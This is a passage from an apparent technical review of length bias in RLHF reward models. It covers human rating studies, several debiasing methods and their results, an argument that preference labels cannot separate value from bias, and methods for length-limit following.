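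Another test by Bharadwaj and colleagues bears on Zhao and colleagues' claim that people prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one. GPT-4o wrote vague and specific answers of roughly the same length, mostly to questions about language technology research. The vague answers touched on many aspects of a topic, while the specific ones covered the most relevant aspect in more depth. Human judges chose the vague answers much less often than reward models did, which suggests that specific information has value regardless of length. But the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise, and they knew what the test was meant to detect.

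### Information and the impression of it

People chose detailed answers about 62% of the time in one study and padded answers about 34% of the time in another. This suggests that they value information but dislike the extra words needed to convey it. If so, the total effect of length is positive and its direct effect is negative.

The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the value of information, though, because the studies differed in several ways, any of which could account for part of it. The first used language model specialists, a broad set of instructions and answers of several hundred words, while the second used crowdworkers and short questions.

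The larger uncertainty is whether people were responding to information or to the appearance of it. A reader who doesn't know the subject can see that an answer contains more details but not whether they are true. Entropy has the same limitation, since an invented statistic can raise it as much as a real one. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without being more accurate, so people could have been responding to appearance. They measured confidence rather than preference, but people probably tend to choose answers they trust more.

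The padded answers are evidence against one version of this worry, that length alone makes an answer look authoritative, because people mostly didn't prefer the longer rewrites. But they had to explain their choices in writing, and they saw both versions side by side, which would have made the padding easy to notice. Someone who reads a single long answer in a chat window has nothing to compare it with and may well be more impressed.

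Given the limits of preference data that Lamparth and colleagues describe, collecting more of the usual kind would not settle how much of the preference for detail is a mistake. Researchers would need answers that differ in known ways. For each question, an editor could write four:

| Version | Length | What the extra words contain |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 words | Nothing extra |
| Padded | 300 words | The same content, worded at greater length |
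| Informative | 300 words | Additional details that are true and relevant |
| Misleading | 300 words | Additional details that sound equally relevant but are false |

Comparing the padded version with the short one would measure the direct effect of length. Comparing the informative version with the padded one would measure how much detail increases people's preference for an answer at equal length. Comparing the misleading version with the padded one would show how much of that increase depends on the details being true. If people chose the misleading version over the padded one as often as they chose the informative version, they would be rewarding answers for seeming informative. Repeating the comparisons with specialists, or with raters who had time to check the claims, would show how much of the preference remains when raters know more.

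## How debiasing methods build the assumption in

If people value information but dislike padding, a good correction would keep the part of a reward model's length dependence that reflects information and remove the part that reflects padding. Few debiasing methods try to separate these parts. Most remove all of the reward that length can predict, and they differ mainly in which answers they compare to estimate it.

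### Changing the training pairs

A developer can balance the preference pairs so that length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens. Where the longer answer won more often than it lost, they dropped wins until they equaled the losses. If the longer answer won 60 of the 100 pairs in a group, they would keep 40 of those wins and all 40 losses.

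Balancing makes preferences between answers to the same prompt independent of length only on average across prompts. Longer answers can still win on explanatory questions if they lose equally often on factual ones. But if longer answers won 60 of 100 comparisons because they were better, balancing discards 20 correct judgements.

The team also tried training on only the half or so of the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident, in case training on the easy pairs made the new model rely on length. Another change, random pairing, adds pairs in which the answer originally rejected for a prompt is preferred to an answer chosen for a different prompt.

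| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Each cell gives the share of test labels that the reward model predicted correctly, then the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

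Balancing cut accuracy on WebGPT to 52.6%, below the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer. Lost data probably doesn't explain the fall, since balancing WebGPT could remove as few as 11 of every 100 pairs. Perhaps the features people cared about were correlated with length, so removing pairs in which the longer answer won also hid the value of a fuller explanation. Or perhaps a model this small could learn little from these labels except length.

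Random pairing did much better: it halved the correlation on WebGPT, and accuracy rose slightly. The reward model could evidently predict people's choices with less dependence on length, so some of that dependence was a fault regardless of what people truly prefer. The added labels are also easy to defend, since even a poor answer to a question is usually more useful than a good answer to a different question.

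### Subtracting a fixed penalty

A length penalty leaves the training data alone and changes the score:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with a penalty of 0.001 points per character. Under this penalty, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another loses one point relative to it. If the two would otherwise score the same, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the longer one a 27% chance of being preferred. Reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty can be severe for one and trivial for another.

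Singhal and colleagues scaled the length penalty to the spread of the rewards. They added $(1 - L/N)\sigma$ to the reward, where $L$ is the response's length, $N$ is a length they didn't want the policy to exceed, and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary. With this penalty, PPO failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. It succeeded on RLCD, but the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

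A fixed penalty corrects for a guess that the reward model over-rewards length by $\alpha$ per unit. If the guess is right, the corrected reward is right too, so the penalty itself does not impose independence in any of its senses. The difficulty is choosing $\alpha$. A developer who raises it until reward and length are uncorrelated has assumed that the correct correlation is zero. If the developer instead tunes it to please a panel of judges, the corrected reward adopts the judges' preferences about length.

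### Training the reward to be uncorrelated with length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, or heads: a quality reward $r^Q$ and a length reward $r^L$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. A further term in the loss pushes length out of one head and into the other:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of training examples. The term is smallest when length has no correlation with the quality reward and a perfect correlation with the length reward. Another term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal, so they draw on different features. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head and use only $r^Q$ to train the policy.

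The loss term imposes zero linear correlation between the quality reward and length in pooled data, because each batch mixes answers to many prompts. The loss applies this term separately to the chosen and rejected answers. After training, the quality reward had a correlation of −0.03 with length on test data, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The quality reward still favoured longer answers. People had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The model agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, and on 45.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter answer. It therefore scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, more often than people chose it. The uncorrected model scored the longer answer higher in about 78%.

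One explanation is that the correlation is calculated across answers pooled from different prompts. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes this correlation but doesn't affect comparisons between those answers. Training can therefore bring the correlation to zero by lowering the scores on prompts that get long answers, without making any comparison less dependent on length.

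Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that reward rises with length in a straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the usual length bias. Then they train a small fitting model that sees only an answer's length and has to produce numbers $\hat{r}$ that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, the reward model minimises

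$$\big|\rho(r, \hat{r})\big| + \text{the Bradley–Terry loss}$$

The two models take turns, training for eight steps each, so that the fitting model can find whatever dependence on length remains.

This is a stronger requirement than zero linear correlation. If the fitting model always found the best possible curve, the average reward would have to be the same at every length. FiMi-RM could therefore remove a preference for medium-length answers, which a straight line would miss. But the comparison is still pooled, and a more flexible curve also removes more of what people may truly prefer. Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattens. They interpret this as the shape of the bias, but we would also expect it if the first 100 tokens usually contained most of what readers needed.

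Wang and colleagues go further and try to equalise the whole distribution of rewards. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise the differences between bins:

$$\sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the reward, so it can detect differences in the spread of rewards as well as in their average. In the earlier two-question example, where short and long answers had equal averages, the MMD would not be zero. When the penalty reaches zero for every pair of bins, reward and binned length are independent in the pooled data.

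Their conditional variant applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. A reward model that gave every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 would incur no penalty, however strongly the raters favoured length, because rewards wouldn't vary within either group. The conditional penalty can remove length dependence that the reward model adds to the labels, but it leaves any length bias in the labels themselves.

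The choice of variant mattered in an experiment where Wang and colleagues planted a phrase in the training data themselves, so they could be confident that less of it was better. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the rest. After ordinary training, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

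They had no such knowledge about length. In that experiment, stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the reward model's rankings, and they took this as a sign of reduced bias, but this measure cannot show when a penalty is too strong.

### Correcting finished scores

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on length:

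$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(L)$$

One debiasing method estimates length bias from the average reward of answers of similar length. The preferred version fits a smooth curve to the scores by length, giving more weight to nearby points and less to outliers. It then subtracts the curve from each score to get the corrected reward. This takes only about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers.

The average reward at a given length includes true value as well as bias, so subtracting it is justified only if true value doesn't change with length. Huang and colleagues are unusually open about this. Their derivation lists "independence of the biased characteristic" among its assumptions:

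$$E\big[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) \,\big|\, L_1, L_2\big] = 0$$

This assumes that, for any two lengths, people's true preference favors neither the longer nor the shorter answer on average. That is a strong assumption when one answer has 50 words and the other has 400. When Hu and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4's concise answers with its ordinary ones, people chose the concise answer only 10.8% of the time. If the assumption holds for those answers, nearly all of the preference for the ordinary ones was a mistake.

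The assumption also doesn't quite justify the calculation. It concerns two answers to the same prompt, but the curve comes from answers to all prompts together, and independence within each prompt doesn't imply independence in the pooled data. If the curve rises only because some prompts get both longer answers and higher rewards, subtracting it will penalize longer answers relative to shorter ones to the same prompt.

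Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the reward model's internal activity instead of its scores. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, or with one of four other features such as bold text, and hold those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. This removes any effect length has through those neurons, including any preference for length that people share. A neuron that tracks length may also track how much an answer explains.

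### Writing new pairs

Some researchers add artificial comparisons whose correct labels they think they know. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) expands random pairing into a fuller scheme. It separates two influences on a rater's choice: a contextual signal, which reflects how well the answers address the prompt, and a context-free artifact, which depends on the answers alone. It counts length and formatting as artifacts.

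To stop the reward model from relying on artifacts, they combine each prompt with answers written for other prompts and label the new pairs by rule:

| Answers in the pair | Label |
|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | The rater's original choice |
| One written for this prompt, one for another | The answer to this prompt wins |
| Both written for other prompts | Tie |

Each prompt gets four more answers, taken from two other examples, which makes up to 14 new pairs. A long answer to the wrong question is labeled worse than a short answer to the right one, and its pairing with a short answer to another wrong question is labeled a tie.

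These labels impose a kind of content-fixed independence, but only for irrelevant answers. If two answers are both useless to the reader, length doesn't make either better, which is hard to dispute. The labels still allow longer answers to be better when they are relevant, and the best length to vary with the prompt.

Liu and colleagues treat everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. This is doubtful, because readers value clear writing and truth, though clarity and the truth of most statements depend only on the answer. If readers welcomed detail on nearly every question, its average value would seem not to depend on the prompt, and the scheme would class detail as an artifact, like bold text. Liu and colleagues prove that the artifact has no influence on labels in the augmented data, but this follows largely from the rules they used to assign those labels.

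*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a similar diagram, in which the artifact is independent of both the prompt and the user's intention. Length doesn't fit that description well, since people who ask for an explanation generally get longer answers than people who ask for a date.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also add tied pairs, but don't name the spurious features in advance. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for each question, such as factuality. They then create pairs that differ mainly in other ways and label them ties. Whether appropriate length counts as a reason to prefer an answer depends on whether the language model lists it.

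*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) comes closest to targeting the direct effect of length. Kim, Oh and Lee started from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites are content-fixed, meaning they change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler. The others are length-fixed and change the meaning at roughly the same length, for example by swapping in different information.

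Kim and colleagues use the content-fixed rewrites to test whether a reward model prefers an answer for its length. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. They rewrite A to about B's length, giving A′, and score the pair again. If the model now ranks B above A′, they conclude that it had preferred A for its length. They flagged a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the ranking, which happened for 47.4% of pairs. For flagged pairs, they trained the reward model to score B above A′, and A above a version of equal length with worse content.

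These pairs impose content-fixed independence, or more exactly, no direct effect of length on reward. A longer answer can still earn a higher reward by containing more. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume, among other things, that someone can change an answer's length without changing its content, and that any preference between answers of equal length reflects content.

A padded answer can easily be shortened without changing anything else, but when every sentence contributes something, cutting the answer to a third of its length loses information. A reversed ranking may then reflect that loss rather than the change in length. Kim and colleagues used a trained classifier to remove rewrites that had changed the meaning, but it rejected only about 1,000 of 474,000, so either GPT-4o-mini almost always preserved the meaning or the classifier was lenient. The new labels also come from a reward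 model's scores on the rewritten pairs, not from human judgments.

They treat a preference for the longer of two answers with equal content as length bias, which few would contest. But their rules also classify a preference for the shorter one as "implausible". In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of padded answers, the majority preferred the shorter answer in about two-thirds of the pairs.

### Why preference labels can't divide value from bias

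All these methods have to add something that preference labels don't contain. Suppose a rater's choices depend on the sum of an answer's true value $V$ and a bias $B$:

$$U(x,y) = V(x,y) + B(x,y)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to $U$, and a reward model trained on enough choices will learn $U$ up to a shift for each prompt. Now pick any number $c$ and define

$$V' = V + cL, \qquad B' = B - cL$$

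For every answer, $V' + B' = V + B$. The first answer's lead over the second is therefore the same on both accounts, for every pair:

$$d' = (V'_1 + B'_1) - (V'_2 + B'_2) = (V_1 + B_1) - (V_2 + B_2) = d$$

Changing $c$ doesn't change any predicted choice or the loss on any dataset, so preference labels can't be evidence for one value of $c$ over another. If $c$ is positive, longer answers are worth more than we thought and raters are less biased towards them; if it is negative, the reverse is true.

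The same argument works if we replace $cL$ with any other function of length, including one that varies by prompt. It also applies to pairs with the same content. Carefully built pairs like those of Kim and colleagues can isolate the direct effect of length on choices, but they can't show how much of that effect is a mistake.

Liu and colleagues prove a related but narrower result, that if the contextual signal and the artifact are perfectly correlated, we can't tell from labels whether the artifact influences choices. Data in which quality and length aren't perfectly correlated would solve that problem. But even if everyone agreed on the size of an influence on choices, we couldn't tell from such data whether it was a preference or an error.

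A developer can only settle the matter by assumption or with other evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separating such factors without supervision requires built-in assumptions, and theirs is that quality has no correlation with length. Shen and colleagues similarly assume that representation learning can disentangle the features behind length bias and send them to separate experts. Leaving the reward uncorrected also assumes something, that raters have no length bias. Other evidence could come from checked choices. A developer who accepts them as the standard can estimate the bias by subtracting the effect of length on checked choices from its effect on quick ones.

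### A correction that reverses the ranking

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let $L$ be standardised length, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and let $e$ be a part of quality unrelated to length. Longer answers tend to contain more information, but each also costs reading time, and raters are biased towards length:

- information is $0.6L + e$
- true value is information minus $0.2L$, which makes $0.4L + e$
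- the raters' choices follow true value plus $0.5L$, which makes $0.9L + e$

A reward model that learns the choices perfectly has a slope of 0.9 on length. Full decorrelation subtracts $0.9L$ and leaves $e$. Answer A, with $L = 1$ and $e = 0.4$, has a true value of 0.8. Answer B, with $L = -1$ and $e = 0.6$, has a true value of 0.2, so A is better.

| Correction | Amount subtracted | Reward for A | Reward for B | Predicted share choosing A |
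|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 83% |
| Remove the direct effect | 0.3L | 1.0 | 0.0 | 73% |
| Remove the rater bias | 0.5L | 0.8 | 0.2 | 65% |
| Remove all dependence on length | 0.9L | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% |

The decorrelated reward ranks answer B first because B is a little better than most answers of its length. Answer A is longer and contains more of what readers wanted, but full decorrelation compares each answer with others of similar length, so it leaves out the value that longer answers have in common.

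The direct effect of length is the $0.5L$ bias minus the $0.2L$ penalty for reading time. Removing this effect gets the order right but still overrates A, because this also removes the penalty.

Subtracting $0.5L$ recovers the true values exactly. But the data determine only the total slope, 0.9. If the true value were $0.1L + e$ and the bias $0.8L$, every rater would make each choice with the same probability as before, but the right correction would be $0.8L$. A and B would then each be worth 0.5.

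### When a rough correction is still worthwhile

A large bias is worth correcting even if we don't know its exact size. To see how the size matters, we can calculate how often each reward ranks the worse of two randomly drawn answers first. We keep true value at $0.4L + e$ and assume that $L$ and $e$ are independent and have the same normal distribution.

| Rater bias | Pairs misranked with no correction | Pairs misranked after full decorrelation |
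|---|---|---|
| 0.1L | 3% | 12% |
| 0.5L | 11% | 12% |
| 1.5L | 22% | 12% |

Full decorrelation makes the same errors whatever the bias, because it always leaves $e$. It adds errors when the bias is small, makes little difference when the bias is 0.5, and almost halves the errors when the bias is large. So to justify a correction, a developer only needs to know that the bias is large compared with the true value of length, not its exact size.

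Tests on real reward models fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues applied their calibration to 33 reward models and raised scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels, by an average of 3.11 points, with larger gains for the more strongly biased models. Shinoda and colleagues compared two models, FsfairX and GRM, on most of the same benchmark. FsfairX was much more accurate when the better answer was longer (95.1%) than when it was shorter (77.9%). A fixed penalty raised its overall accuracy from 86.7% to 89.7%, and Huang and colleagues' calibration raised it to 90.1%. GRM had almost no such gap, and neither correction changed its accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

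A crude correction can help even when it makes the reward model less accurate. On Stack, balancing the data lowered the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' reward model by eight points. Yet simulated judges preferred the policy trained on it to the standard policy in 57% of comparisons, and its responses averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, the policy trained with balanced data won only 44% of comparisons.

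The corrections can also overshoot on the same model they helped. Shinoda and colleagues tested FsfairX on RM-Bench, where the right answer is sometimes more elaborately styled than the wrong one and sometimes plainer. Without correction, the model was right 88.4% of the time when the right answer was the elaborate one and 49.8% when it was the plain one. After Huang and colleagues' calibration, the figures were 59.6% and 80.1%. The model now favoured plain answers over elaborate ones, and its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The fixed penalty shifted the balance less, to 82.4% and 59.6%, and raised overall accuracy to 73.0%.

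## When the question or the user calls for a longer answer

Most corrections for length treat every prompt alike, but people don't always want the same length. They may ask for a long answer, ask a question that needs one, or prefer detail. All three cases count against within-prompt independence, but content-fixed independence fails only when someone wants a certain length for its own sake.

### Three kinds of demand

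When a prompt explicitly asks for a detailed answer or a 50-word answer, the value of an answer varies with its length, so within-prompt independence fails. But someone who asks for detail wants information and gains nothing from the same information in twice as many words, so content-fixed independence can still hold. It fails when someone asks for 50 words, perhaps to fill in a form, because the same points in 80 words are worth less to them.

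A question can also need a long answer without mentioning length. A ten-word explanation of how a bill becomes law would leave out most of the steps. A longer answer is better, up to a point, but only because the extra words describe more steps.

A lasting preference for longer or shorter answers belongs to the user rather than the prompt. The earlier definitions of independence don't include the user, so we add the user $u$ and write the value of an answer as $V(x, c, l, u)$. As with raters who disagree, value can then depend on length for every user but not on average across users.

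| Demand | Within-prompt independence | Content-fixed independence |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain in detail" | Fails for this prompt | Can hold |
| "Answer in 50 words" | Fails for this prompt | Fails for this prompt |
| The question needs a long answer | Fails for this prompt | Can hold |
| The user likes detail | Fails for this user | Can hold |
| The user likes long or short texts as such | Fails for this user | Fails for this user |

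None of these refutes pooled independence, because prompts that call for long answers may be offset by others that call for short ones.

A single counterexample refutes within-prompt independence as a claim about all prompts. Someone who wants to debias a reward model can still reply that the exceptions are rare. For explicit length limits, this reply has some support. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) report in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* that only three of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval state one. Questions that need a long answer are probably far more common, but they are harder to count.

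There is little evidence on whether some people consistently prefer longer answers. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examines preference pairs for a range of personas. Chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, but for AI professors the chosen answers were clearly longer. The paper suggests that this difference comes from an assumption that professors like detailed responses. GPT-4 appears to have generated the preferences, so they may not match what professors actually want.

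### Reward models that barely use the question

A reward model can judge whether an answer's length suits the question only if its scores depend on the question. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested for this dependence in six reward models trained on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with human-ranked answers. They replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with another random prompt, then scored the same two answers again.

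The reward models were about as accurate with the question replaced (56–65%) as with the original (56–64%), and they picked the same answer in 85–92% of cases. Always picking the longer answer would have been about 60% accurate.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models' scores may depend more on the prompt. But a reward model that behaves like this can't treat a request for an explanation differently from a request for a date. Subtracting a length penalty from its scores would make it favour long answers less for both.

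### Weighting length by question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the weight on length vary with the prompt. Like ODIN, their method has a quality head and a length head, but it keeps the length head after training. A third head, the prompt analyser, reads only the prompt and decides how much the length reward should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_l(x,y)$$

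Here $r_q$ is the quality reward, $r_l$ is the length reward and $w(x)$ is the analyser's weight. The method is called adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM).

This formula can represent preferences that a single correction for all prompts can't. In the earlier two-question example, 200 extra tokens lowered the factual answer's value by 0.4 and raised the explanatory answer's by 0.4. If $r_l$ is length in hundreds of tokens, weights of −0.2 for the factual question and +0.2 for the explanatory one reproduce both differences, even if the quality head scores the long and short answers equally.

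The combined reward, the quality head and the length head are each trained to predict the raters' choices. Additional loss terms keep quality and length in separate heads, as in ODIN.

ALBM can adapt to the question and still reproduce raters' mistakes, because its analyser learns only from preference labels how well length predicts choices on similar questions. If raters tend to skim answers to technical questions and pick the longer one, the analyser will learn to give length more weight on those questions, whether or not the extra length helps anyone.

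Bu and colleagues tested the method on WebGPT with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. They divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" subsets and measured how often each reward model disagreed with the human choice.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Failures, "length-sensitive" | Failures, "length-neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
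| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

They conclude that balancing and ODIN overcorrect, suppressing length even on questions where people want longer answers. They say "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a longer answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a direct one. The first example is odd, since it asks for simplicity rather than length.

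The main flaw is how the subsets were defined. A pair counted as length-sensitive if the chosen answer was the longer one, and as length-neutral if it was the shorter one. Neither label depends on what the prompt asked for, so two pairs of answers to the same question could end up in different subsets.

Under this definition, a failure on length-sensitive data means that the reward model scored the shorter answer higher when the rater preferred the longer one. A model that always picked the longer answer would have no failures on that subset but would fail on every length-neutral pair. Any correction that makes a reward model favour long answers less will tend to add failures on the length-sensitive subset and remove them from the length-neutral one. This would happen even if the raters' liking for length were entirely a mistake, so we can't conclude from this pattern that ODIN removed a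 legitimate preference.

From the uncorrected model's overall accuracy in the same figures, we can infer that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs. We can then calculate that the uncorrected model scored the longer answer higher about 74% of the time, compared with 48% for both balancing and ODIN and 60% for ALBM. ALBM came closest to the raters, even though its correlation with length was also the closest to zero. This is another case where the pooled correlation is a poor guide to comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

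A weaker correction applied equally to every prompt could also bring the rate to 60%. However, ALBM distinguished better between pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and pairs where they hadn't. It scored the longer answer higher in 70% of the first group and 47% of the second, a gap of 23 points. The gap was 16 points for both the uncorrected model and ODIN, and 18 for balancing. So ALBM probably did more than apply a weaker correction. But Bu and colleagues don't report results for a version with the same weight for every prompt, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the analyser.

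ALBM was one point more accurate than the uncorrected model, though the gain wasn't consistent. It also did better on RM-static, a set of multi-turn dialogues (65.1% against 63.4%), but slightly worse on Stack and with two other base models. It beat balancing and ODIN in all these tests.

### Comparing forums and policies

Another of Bu and colleagues' tests groups the data by what people were asking about. They took questions from four categories of SHP, a preference dataset: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. For each category they calculated how strongly human ratings correlated with answer length, then compared this with how much each reward model relied on length:

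$$\text{Length effect} = \big|\,\mathrm{Acc}(\text{chosen lengthened, rejected shortened}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{chosen shortened, rejected lengthened})\,\big|$$

If a reward model relies heavily on length, its accuracy will rise when the chosen answer is lengthened and the rejected one shortened, and fall when the opposite is done. The length effect is the difference between these two accuracies, so 80% and 50% would give 0.3. The uncorrected model had a higher length effect in every category, while ODIN had a lower one. Bu and colleagues report that ALBM's length effect followed the human correlations across categories more closely.

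This supports the claim that the demand for length depends on the topic better than the subsets do, because nobody sorted the questions by which answer had won. But with only four categories, a similar trend could easily arise by chance. The absolute value also omits the direction of the effect, so a reward model that strongly penalised length would look the same as one that strongly rewarded it. And the human ratings may contain length bias, which a model that matched them would share.

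The team then trained a policy with each reward model. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward, whose answers averaged 261 in length.

| Reward used to train the policy | Average length | Wins–losses, all | Wins–losses, "length-sensitive" | Wins–losses, "length-neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 198 | 16–50 | 12–52 | 20–48 |
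| Length-balanced data | 125 | 25–45 | 20–56 | 30–34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28–31 | 26–40 | 30–22 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37–28 | 40–30 | 34–26 |

The win and loss figures are percentages, and the rest were ties. ALBM's policy beat the uncorrected one while giving shorter answers, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain that result. It could explain part of ALBM's advantage over the other two corrections, whose policies gave shorter answers than ALBM's. The percentages for the two subsets are all even, which suggests that each subset had 50 questions. If so, a lead of 37 wins to 28 losses could easily be luck.

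These results partly support dividing the questions into these subsets. The policies trained on balanced data and on ODIN did worse on the length-sensitive questions, even though the judge was comparing new answers. If the labels were unrelated to how much length a question needed, each policy should have done about equally well on both subsets. Questions where a longer answer once won may therefore benefit more from length on average, at least as judged by GPT-4o, but the samples are too small to say how much more.

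### Training on stated limits

Yuan and colleagues argue that many prompts don't determine a best length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the person is using a voice assistant or a laptop. Existing corrections are designed to find an optimal length, which presupposes that one exists. Yuan and colleagues prefer to state the length in the prompt and train models to follow it.

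One test of how well models obey length limits added a limit to each AlpacaEval instruction that didn't already have one. The limit was the length of the shortest of three leading models' answers to the original instruction. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it 49.3% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus 37.0% of the time. Those models are old, but *LARFT* (2026) still calls precise length control a persistent challenge. It trains models to recognise how long their own answers are, which raised scores on three tests of length instructions by an average of 20.9 points.

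Yuan and colleagues' training method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), creates new preference pairs from old ones. Suppose a rater preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. LIFT adds the pair again with a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, so the label stays the same. It also adds the pair with a limit between the two lengths, such as 150 words. The longer answer exceeds this limit, so the shorter one becomes the preferred answer.

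This reversal makes the best length depend on the prompt. A reward that ignored length would have to rank the two answers the same way under both limits. A general length penalty worked less well than training on the new pairs. With Llama-2-70B, answers broke the limit 65.8% of the time after standard DPO, 45.0% after DPO with a strong length penalty, and 7.1% after LIFT. When Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original values, LIFT's violation rate stayed below 10%, while standard DPO's rose to almost 100%.

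The tests also treated the limit as absolute, so an answer one word over lost automatically. That suits a form with a fixed number of boxes, but most people who ask for 150 words would probably accept 155. The tests only covered maximum lengths, so they don't show whether models would follow a request for at least 500 words.

Cai and colleagues found that reward models trained on this kind of data quickly learned to follow length limits but got worse at judging quality, apparently because checking the limit was an easier way to predict the label.

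### Comparing prompts instead of answers

Their alternative keeps the answer the same and changes the prompt. Let $y_c$ be the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $y_r$ the rejected one. They write a prompt $x^1$ by adding a limit that $y_c$ breaks, and a prompt $x^2$ by adding a limit that $y_r$ meets. The reward model then learns that

$$r(x, y_c) > r(x^1, y_c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(x^2, y_r) > r(x, y_r)$$

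Cai and colleagues add comparisons to the original preference pairs in which the answer stays the same but the question gains a length limit. A chosen answer of 200 words should score higher as a reply to the original question than to the same question with "150 words or less" added. A rejected answer of 120 words should score higher with that limit than without it. Creating these comparisons doesn't require another language model.

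The new comparisons don't directly penalise length bias. Suppose the reward includes a bias $b(L)$ that depends only on the answer's length. Both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, so the bias cancels:

$$\big[q(x,y) + b(L)\big] - \big[q(x^1,y) + b(L)\big] = q(x,y) - q(x^1,y)$$

Unlike most debiasing methods, the method therefore doesn't build in any of the senses of independence. If it reduces length bias, it has to do so indirectly. Cai and colleagues hypothesise that a model which has learned to recognise length explicitly will stop scoring length as if it were quality.

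They tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the answers in each test pair at different lengths. Each pair became two, one in which the rejected answer was longer and one in which it was shorter, so ranking by length alone would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 54–61%, ODIN 56–68%, and the new method 70–73%. In a policy trained with the larger of two reward models, switching from the ordinary reward to the new one cut the average answer length from 597 to 277 and raised the win rate against the starting model from 40.3% to 49.3%.

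The large gain may not come from better handling of length. In the added data, the chosen answers always break the limit and the rejected answers always meet it. A reward model could therefore rank these pairs correctly by favouring the kind of answers people had liked, without using length at all. That would amount to extra training on quality, which could raise its test score. Cai and colleagues also report better compliance with length instructions, which this shortcut alone wouldn't explain.

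The test may penalize reward models for valuing useful details. To lengthen a rejected answer, GPT-4o was told to "add relevant details or elaborations". The longer version might then be the more useful one, but the test still counts it as worse. A further check by GPT-4o was supposed to catch changes in quality, but it may have missed some.

Training on only one half of the new comparisons removed the benefit, and accuracy was 50–59%. Reward models trained on only the chosen answers learned to mark an answer down whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the answer met it.

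### Verbosity settings

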